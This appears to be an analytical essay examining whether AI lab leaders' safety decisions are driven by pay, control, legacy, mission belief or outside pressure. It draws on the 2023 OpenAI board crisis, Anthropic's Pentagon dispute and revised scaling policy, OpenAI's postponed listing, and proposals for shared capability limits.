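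### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman is the best evidence that other people can overrule those formally in charge of a lab. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of its nonprofit board fired him, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

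Altman had no direct equity. Three of the four directors who fired him, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent and had none either. The fourth, Sutskever, had about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares, according to evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He sent the independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. In a 2025 deposition, he said he did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive when Altman left.

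The dispute was mainly about honesty. Toner said soon afterwards that the board had acted over a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). But the honesty and safety issues overlapped. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board.

Within a day, by November 18, Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $13 billion in OpenAI, had its lawyers draw up papers for a new company that could take in OpenAI's people, at the direction of its chief executive, Satya Nadella (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella said he wanted to stop them from founding their own company or joining a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).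 Late that weekend he announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

By Monday about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Sutskever signed three days after voting to fire Altman.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but that these were not such circumstances. Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer had pressed her to reverse the decision.

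Altman was back five days after his dismissal. He testified that he returned because he "cared about the mission and the people", according to California Insider. Three of the four directors who had fired him resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. He said he had proposed mostly business leaders because "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Taylor, who became the board's chair, testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones.

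### Why Microsoft's offer mattered so much

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board because it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible. In a simplified example, an employee has $1 million of unvested shares, which they lose if they quit. If a fraction *f* of the staff leave, the shares are worth 1 − 0.9*f* million dollars. The employee does better by leaving whenever an outside job is worth more than the shares.

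If the best other job is worth an extra $200,000, the employee should leave only if they expect more than 89% of their colleagues to go. If Microsoft offers an extra $600,000, the threshold falls to 44%. The first 500 signers were about 65% of the staff, enough to start an exodus with Microsoft's offer but not without it. The amounts are invented, but they show that a public list of names was powerful because each signature made it riskier for everyone else to stay.

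The board's legal authority didn't help much here. It could dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement.

### Money or loyalty?

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from $27 billion earlier that year, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee whose shares had been worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could have expected about $3.2 million. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

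But the timing is also consistent with motives other than money. Many employees liked Altman, or believed that OpenAI's work was important and that the board was about to wreck it. The directors also gave them very little explanation. Even Nadella couldn't get a clear answer from the board, and he suggested that jealousy or miscommunication was behind the dismissal. Some employees may have signed simply because almost everyone around them had.

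If money had been the main reason for signing, employees with a lot of shares to sell should have been more likely to sign than recent hires with few or none, but nobody has published the signatures alongside the shareholdings. More than 90% of the staff signed, so many signers must have had little to gain from the sale, although they too could expect future grants.

Sutskever's behaviour is the hardest to explain by money alone. He put about $4 billion at risk when he voted to fire Altman. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity, and said he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. His testimony is weak evidence of his motives, but his vote is much stronger because it could have cost him a fortune. His decision to sign the letter is consistent with concern for either his equity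 or the company.

Murati's role is also hard to explain by share prices. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but didn't publicly defend his removal. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

The crisis shows that staff and a major investor could defeat a board that had full legal control. It is weaker evidence that they would defeat a cautious chief executive. The employees were defending a leader they liked against directors most of them hardly knew, and nobody had asked them to accept a long delay to a model. If they had trusted Altman's reasons for such a delay, their loyalty might have protected him from investors.

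### Staff with more at stake than the founders

Employees at both labs now have far more money at stake than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Adjusted for inflation, that was about six times the average at Google before it went public. Across roughly 4,000 employees, the total was about $6 billion, or 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue.

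At Anthropic, the shares behind outstanding staff options and stock units were worth $232.5 billion at the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That averages $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, before tax and the small cost of exercising the options. This average can't be compared directly with the OpenAI figure, which covers only one year's pay. It also doesn't show the large differences between early employees and recent hires.

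A 10% fall from the offer price would cost the holders of these awards about $23 billion, compared with $14 billion for the seven cofounders. Staff have also pledged less of their stock to charity, roughly a tenth of the pool compared with the cofounders' 80%. An Anthropic leader who didn't care about money would still have to persuade thousands of people who might care about it.

These shares also make it expensive to leave. The stock units had not vested when the company listed, and they were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, or $16 million per employee. Someone who resigns because the lab is moving too fast or too slowly may have to give up a fortune, so large unvested awards weaken employees' threat to quit. In 2023 Microsoft's offer reduced that cost for everyone at once.

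Paying staff in shares can also push them towards caution, if they have to wait a long time to sell. Their incentive to move fast is likely to be strongest just before a large group of them can sell.

### The computing bill

OpenAI came to depend on investors because it needed computing power. Altman told the jury that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI required, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed funding. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," he said, comparing the difference in capability to that between an ant and a cat.

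Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI is still private and publishes no comparable list. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In early 2026, the company reportedly told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The two OpenAI figures cover different periods, and some of the deals behind the $1.4 trillion were not firm contracts.

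Anthropic would have to pay much of its cloud computing bill even if it left the computers idle. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to make up the difference. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft breaches it or fails to deliver some of the capacity.

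Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, equal to 15% of what it owes for computing and other purchases in the year from October 2026. The company told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

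The table shows what would happen if revenue stopped growing. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67.8 billion a year at that pace.

| Period | Payments due | Revenue with no growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $67.8 billion | $2.9 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $220.4 billion | $160.5 billion |

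Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and raised about $92 billion more in its offering before fees. That would cover the shortfall and leave about $60 billion, or $14 billion a year, for staff and other expenses. The company could survive for some time without growth, but it would be spending the money it needs to compete.

A short delay is much easier to afford. If delaying a model by three months cut Anthropic's revenue by a fifth during that time, the company would lose about $3.4 billion, or 1.5% of the money it has. The computing bill makes a long slowdown difficult, but it can't explain why a lab would refuse to spend a few more weeks testing a model.

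The contracts don't force Anthropic to train more powerful models, either. It could use the same computers to serve existing models to customers or to do safety research. However, customers might leave once rivals had better models, so the pressure from the computing bill depends heavily on how close those rivals are.

Leaders also have some say in how tightly these contracts bind them. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. A leader who wanted the flexibility to slow down later could choose to pay that premium, although investors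 might object to the lower profits.

### When suppliers are also investors

Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so they have two reasons to want it to grow. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic's growth then slowed and it missed the targets, it could lose both sales and investment. Amazon has capped its stake at 12% and has a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft has also supplied OpenAI with both money and computing power, according to Luciano-Adams.

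An investor can depend on a lab as much as the lab depends on the investor. In April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Nadella wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. He called the investment a "one-way door". That dependence helps explain why Microsoft tried so hard to keep Altman and his staff together in 2023. An investor with no good alternative may accept a delay rather than force out the people who build the models.

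### When a rival ships first

Anthropic dropped its safety commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and its leaders have cited rivals as a reason. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Kaplan, one of the cofounders, as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic raised $30 billion the same month, so investors may have mattered too, though nothing shows that they asked for the change.

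The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic won't slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He also notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it develops AI that can help improve itself. According to Rijo, the company added a week later that its models might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Anthropic therefore expects to need a capability that calls for extra care under its own safety policy.

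These statements don't prove that Anthropic has no choice. Lawyers fill a prospectus with everything that could go wrong, because investors can sue over a risk the company left out. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI, and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. If he's right, the prospectus is better evidence of how leaders talk to investors than of how they would act.

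### Leaders whom investors can't remove

The case against this view is strongest at Anthropic. Its investors can't vote the cofounders out, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. They could refuse to provide more money, but Anthropic already has over $220 billion. They also bought their shares after reading that the company must balance their returns against its public mission. Shareholders couldn't stop Anthropic's leaders from holding back a model for three months.

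Staff could still cause trouble for leaders, and the prospectus gives them a formal role. Anthropic has created a class of stock for employees other than the cofounders, which carries no economic rights but lets its holders vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the rules as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would strengthen leaders against outsiders but make them more dependent on their staff. In a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when staff signed a letter, employees with tens of billions of dollars of unvested stock might be able to decide the outcome by voting.

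Altman has no such share, but the crisis may have given him similar protection. Any director who considers dismissing him knows that more than 700 people once threatened to leave with him. He could use that loyalty to defend a delay as easily as a fast release.

Labs with similar investors, suppliers and rivals have also made different choices about safety. For example, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic told investors that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed frontier training by more than a month. Such differences would be hard to explain if outside pressure left labs only one possible decision.

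Defenders of the pressure view can reply that these differences are small compared with what the labs have in common, which is that they are all still building more powerful models as fast as their funding allows. Founders with locked-in voting control still can't make customers stay, and they reached that position by raising money and keeping up with rivals for years. Outside pressure could leave leaders free to choose whether to test a model for four weeks or twelve, but not to stop building more powerful ones.

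### How to tell whether leaders can choose

A change of leader can test this view if money and competition stay about the same. Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed executives who moved between large American companies and found that they kept some of their habits, such as how much they invested or borrowed. This suggests that leaders generally have some room to choose. Google DeepMind changed its chief executive in August 2026 but kept the same owner and rivals. If it starts testing models for a much longer or shorter time than before, the leader probably matters. But its next flagship model was already late, which would make any change harder to interpret.

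Researchers could also compare how labs respond to the same event. If a rival releases a much better model and five labs each cut their planned testing by about three weeks, pressure is the more likely explanation. If two labs cut testing by six weeks and the other three don't cut it at all, the leaders had more freedom, particularly if those three labs were no richer or further ahead than the two that cut.

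The most informative case would be a leader who held back an important model for months while customers left, against the wishes of investors and much of the staff. If that leader kept the job and could still raise money, other leaders could no longer say they had no choice. If the staff revolted and the board gave in, the OpenAI crisis would look more like a sign of what any leader who wants to slow down would face than a dispute about one popular chief executive.

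## What leaders did when safety cost money or speed

In five episodes, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic faced a safety trade-off or said they did. Four are decisions from 2026, and the fifth dates from Mira Murati's time at OpenAI and was revealed in court in 2026. Each account of leaders' motives predicts something different about such episodes.

| Account | What leaders should do | What would count against it |
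|---|---|---|
| Pay horizon | Take risks, and avoid expensive disputes, shortly before insiders can sell shares | A costly act of caution in the run-up to a listing |
| Control | Accept lost revenue, but resist limits that other people could enforce | Giving a veto to someone the leader can't overrule |
| Legacy | Hurry to be first, but take care over disasters that would carry their name | Costly caution that nobody hears about |
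| Belief in a mission | Give up revenue where their doctrine demands it, and stay in the race | Abandoning a principle once it becomes expensive |
| Outside pressure | Act like other leaders who face the same investors, staff and rivals | Leaders under the same pressure choosing differently |

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It did not allow the military to use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit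 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each restriction. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Only his objection to fully autonomous weapons was about safety in the narrow sense. He said today's models are too unreliable to run them. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable.

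Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its restrictions. He said the threats "do not change our position". His refusal is better evidence of motive than most of what lab leaders do, because he knew roughly what the consequences might be before he refused.

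Hegseth carried out the second threat on March 3, when he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

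Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the retaliation claim.

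On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The refusal counts against the explanation that leaders act for pay, since a leader who wanted the highest price for their shares would be unlikely to start a dispute with the US government nine months before a listing. But the cofounders could easily afford it. If the dispute took $5 billion off Anthropic's value, a cofounder with 1.4% of the company would lose $70 million, of which only $14 million would come from the shares they mean to keep. The $200 million contract was worth about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, though the company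 was much smaller in February.

OpenAI and Musk's xAI agreed to Pentagon contracts, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), so they chose differently from Anthropic despite having the same customer and similar needs for money. This counts against a strong version of the outside-pressure account, though the comparison is loose because the contracts may have differed in other ways.

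The best rival explanation is that Anthropic's leaders wanted control. A powerful outsider demanded that they give up their say over how people use Claude, and they sacrificed a lot to keep it. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, came close to making this argument in court when she warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Amodei denied wanting that kind of power. He wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

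Amodei's statement slightly favours the view that he acted from belief rather than a desire for control. He wrote that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. If Congress banned it, Anthropic would no longer need its own rule. A leader who cared about the outcome would welcome that, while one who enjoyed having the final say would lose it. Amodei may also have held firm to keep the support of Anthropic's staff, many of whom joined because of the company's reputation for safety.

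### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it has used since 2023 to manage catastrophic risks. In the old version, Anthropic set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and committed to pause if a model was about to cross one before the matching safeguards were ready. The new version drops that commitment.

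Anthropic (2026) attributed the change mainly to the failure of its original plan. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the tests turned out to be too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

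These reasons have some independent support, although companies often give similar ones when they lower a standard. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. They also note that the promise was never absolute. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

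Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. In that case, Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

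The two commitments leave a large gap between them. Suppose Anthropic is about to build such a model and a rival with poor safeguards is close behind. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This is roughly the situation lab leaders say they are in.

The main drawback of the change was a loss of trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think no lab's safety promises are worth anything. In return, Anthropic no longer risked having to stop while other labs continued.

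Every account in the table can explain this decision:

- **Pay horizon:** a promise to stop training is a risk to investors, and Anthropic raised $30 billion that month.
- **Control:** the leaders removed a limit on themselves.
- **Legacy:** a pause could have let someone else be first.
- **Belief:** Anthropic's doctrine always put staying at the front ahead of stopping.
- **Outside pressure:** the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost.

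Outside pressure is probably the best explanation for what these leaders did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. The two had very different equity stakes and voting power, so their agreement suggests that competition shaped their view, though they may also have agreed because the view suited them both.

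Within two days, Anthropic's leaders gave up one safety promise and refused to give up two others. Their shares, votes and plans for a listing were the same on both days, so none of these alone can explain the difference. The doctrine can, because under it they should both stay in the race and keep AI from undermining democracy. A simpler explanation is that leaders with almost any motive will keep a principle more readily when they have less to lose by it. Refusing the Pentagon put one group of customers at risk, whereas pausing could have lost Anthropic its place at the front.

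### Altman puts off OpenAI's listing

On September 8, 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Three days later, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, this would be "an ill-advised moment" (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders, and that it had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of ability.

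Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, and going public would give its owners an easy way to sell their shares. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidential papers for a listing in June, and that its annualised revenue grew by 20% between June and July. So the company was giving up, or at least postponing, a valuable listing while its business was growing fast.

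The commercial explanation came first, however. On June 25, eleven weeks before the interview, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. A main consideration was SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, whose shares had jumped after it listed and then fallen sharply. The war with Iran had also unsettled markets, and they were still unsettled in September. If that report was right, the events of September can't have been the original reason for waiting, though they may have settled the matter.

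An owner interested only in money might have made the same choice. Suppose OpenAI could list at $1 trillion in a good market but only $800 billion when investors are nervous. Brockman's stake of about 3.5% would be worth $35 billion in the good market rather than $28 billion, so he would have a financial reason to wait. Altman has no direct equity, so waiting costs him very little. A prospectus would also have to describe OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman partly owns, although there is no evidence that this influenced the decision.

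In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) thought the fears about safety were valid but wondered whether leaders find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Postponing a listing keeps public shareholders away for longer but doesn't make any model safer. The delay would help a leader who wants to slow down as much as one who dislikes answering to shareholders.

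If OpenAI lists as soon as share prices recover, markets were probably the main reason it waited. If prices are high and it still waits for a shared safety standard, Altman's explanation will seem much more plausible.

### Murati's testimony about a skipped review

Murati's testimony in Musk's lawsuit concerns something Altman allegedly said in private, whereas the other four episodes were public decisions that leaders could prepare to explain. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

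If Murati is right, this is the clearest example among the five cases of a leader putting speed ahead of safety. Skipping a review saves time, but Altman had no direct equity that could rise in value from an earlier launch. His motive could have been legacy, control or pressure from rivals, or he may have thought the review was pointless. Murati's account, if true, would also show how little a leader's public statements reveal, because labs cite internal checks such as safety boards as evidence of their care.

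Murati testified under oath, but she could say only what she believed about Altman's honesty. He might have misunderstood the lawyers or passed on advice from someone who had. She now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and had supplied much of the evidence that OpenAI's directors used against him in 2023. Her account also doesn't show how risky the model was, how long a review would have taken, or whether the company released the model without one.

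The episode is still better evidence than several speeches about safety, because nobody outside the company was meant to hear about it, so neither Altman nor Murati was performing for the public.

### A proposal to limit superintelligence

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that labs normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* showed how well OpenAI's models had learned to predict text over time. Pachocki proposed that labs use this measure to set shared safety standards.

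A lab first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and later trains it to be a helpful assistant. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece, so lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight each time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A perplexity of 8 is a loss of about 2.08, and an improvement to 7 lowers the loss to about 1.95.

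Altman and Brockman followed on November 30 with a broader proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the two also wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

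Anthropic replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to using loss alone. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error. A lab could stop just short of a limit on perplexity, put all its remaining resources into reinforcement learning, and build a much more capable model. Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure.

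So far, OpenAI has mainly given up information for the sake of safety. Pachocki admitted that publishing its figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that publishing them was a real sacrifice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Anthropic published its own figures less than two weeks after OpenAI did, so competition may have encouraged openness in this case.

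Shared limits could cost the labs less than they seem to, and might even raise their profits. Suppose two labs split a market worth $120 billion a year, and each spends $50 billion of its $60 billion in revenue on better models to keep its half. Each keeps $10 billion. If both agree to spend only $30 billion and still split the market equally, each keeps $30 billion. So even leaders who cared only about money would want a joint limit. But they would refuse to slow down alone, because they would lose customers to the other lab.

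This makes unilateral steps more informative than joint proposals. OpenAI took one when it published the perplexity figures without knowing whether anyone would follow. Ma reports that Anthropic took another in September, when it promised to give independent evaluators permanent access to the company on the same level as employees.

If leaders are motivated by control, we would expect them to resist limits that other people can enforce. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt individually, each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A lab could later break or rewrite such a promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of whether either company's leaders would accept a veto.

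Staff may also have pushed both companies in this direction. By July 28, 1,134 people, most of them employees of the leading labs, had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. They included 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). That was very roughly a tenth of each company's staff. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed, so they may have been acting on their own beliefs, responding to colleagues, or both.

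Altman and Brockman both signed the proposal, although Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI and Brockman has nearly $30 billion. Either Brockman doubts that limits on AI would reduce OpenAI's value by much, or he cares about something else more than the value of his stake.

### Five leaders compared

The table compares the leaders of five labs. Its grades come from the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. A panel of outside experts grades AI companies on risk assessment, governance, openness and several other areas. These grades predate all four of the 2026 decisions.

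| Leader | Economic stake | Voting control | Pledge | Lab's safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | No direct equity | One seat on the board | At least half his wealth | C+ |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | About 1.3% | One of seven votes on the Class F share | 80% | C+ |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind until August 2026) | Unknown holding in Alphabet | None of note, since Google's founders control Alphabet | None known | C |
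| Musk (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A majority | At least half his wealth | D |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | About 13% | About 61% | 99% of his Meta shares | D |

The labs' grades only partly track their leaders' financial stakes. Altman owns no stake in OpenAI and Amodei owns billions of dollars of Anthropic, but their labs got the same grade. Musk and Zuckerberg have by far the largest stakes, and their labs got the lowest grades, as one would expect if money encouraged haste. But both also run much older businesses that have little to do with AI, so their wealth depends less on any one model than Amodei's does.

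Pledges are an even worse guide. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, a larger fraction than Anthropic's cofounders have promised. The next year Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which would have let him give away most of his wealth and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. The Class F share lets Anthropic's cofounders give away most of their wealth and stay in charge.

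The clearest pattern is that Musk and Zuckerberg, who have the most voting control of anyone in the table, also have the lowest grades. Leaders who want to be careful often argue that they need protection from investors. Voting control gives leaders that protection, but doesn't make them want to be cautious. The pattern could also be luck. If votes had no effect on safety, there would still be a one in ten chance that the two leaders with the most votes would have the lowest grades of the five.

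Belief in the mission isn't a reliable guide to how a leader will handle safety either. Musk warned about AI earlier and more loudly than almost any other businessman, and he helped found OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, but his own lab, xAI, got a D for safety.

The grades are also an imperfect measure of how leaders behave under pressure, because labs score higher for published policies and transparency, which are easier to check than what happens when a launch is late. A lab with good documents could get a C+ and still skip a review. Anthropic got its C+ before it gave up its promise to pause.

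### When caution pays for itself

A decision that looks like a sacrifice can turn out to be good for business. Anthropic lost military customers over its restrictions on Claude, but it also won admirers. Fortune reported that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called the company's statement "a beautiful act of integrity and principle". Companies that worry about what an AI model might do with their data could see a lab that refused the Pentagon as a safer supplier, and researchers who care about safety might be more willing to work for it.

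If the dispute cost Anthropic $5 billion a year in sales, its reputation would have to bring in only about 7% more revenue than it would otherwise have had to make up the loss, based on its third-quarter pace of nearly $70 billion a year. Mowshowitz puts revenue growth in that quarter alone at about 45%. Outsiders can't tell how much of this growth, if any, came from the refusal, or how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute. Anthropic's own estimate of billions in lost business isn't reliable either, because it was suing the government at the time and a larger loss helped its case.

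If Amodei expected the refusal to bring in at least as much money as it lost, financial motives could explain it as well as his beliefs could. That seems unlikely, because the threats were severe and nobody could have predicted how customers would respond. But a company that has built its reputation on safety has more to lose than others by giving in publicly.

Amodei also wrote in his statement that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This supports the belief account, since he has long argued that democracies must stay ahead in AI. But the decision also hurt potential competitors and pleased the US government, and he mentioned it while trying to persuade that government of his loyalty.

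Caution reveals most about a leader's motives when it means giving up a lot of money or time and the leader expects no credit for it. Anthropic accepted a delay of more than a month to protect its models from theft and seems to have said little about it until its prospectus, so this case comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. But protecting the models was also in Anthropic's financial interest, because they are its most valuable property.

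### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Leaders explain their decisions to audiences they want something from. Amodei wrote his refusal while he still hoped to keep the Pentagon as a customer, so he began with his belief in defending democracies and stressed how widely the military used Claude. Altman gave his reason for delaying the listing in the week when Coxon's resignation had alarmed the public. Both may have been sincere, but they had good reasons to say the same things even if they weren't.

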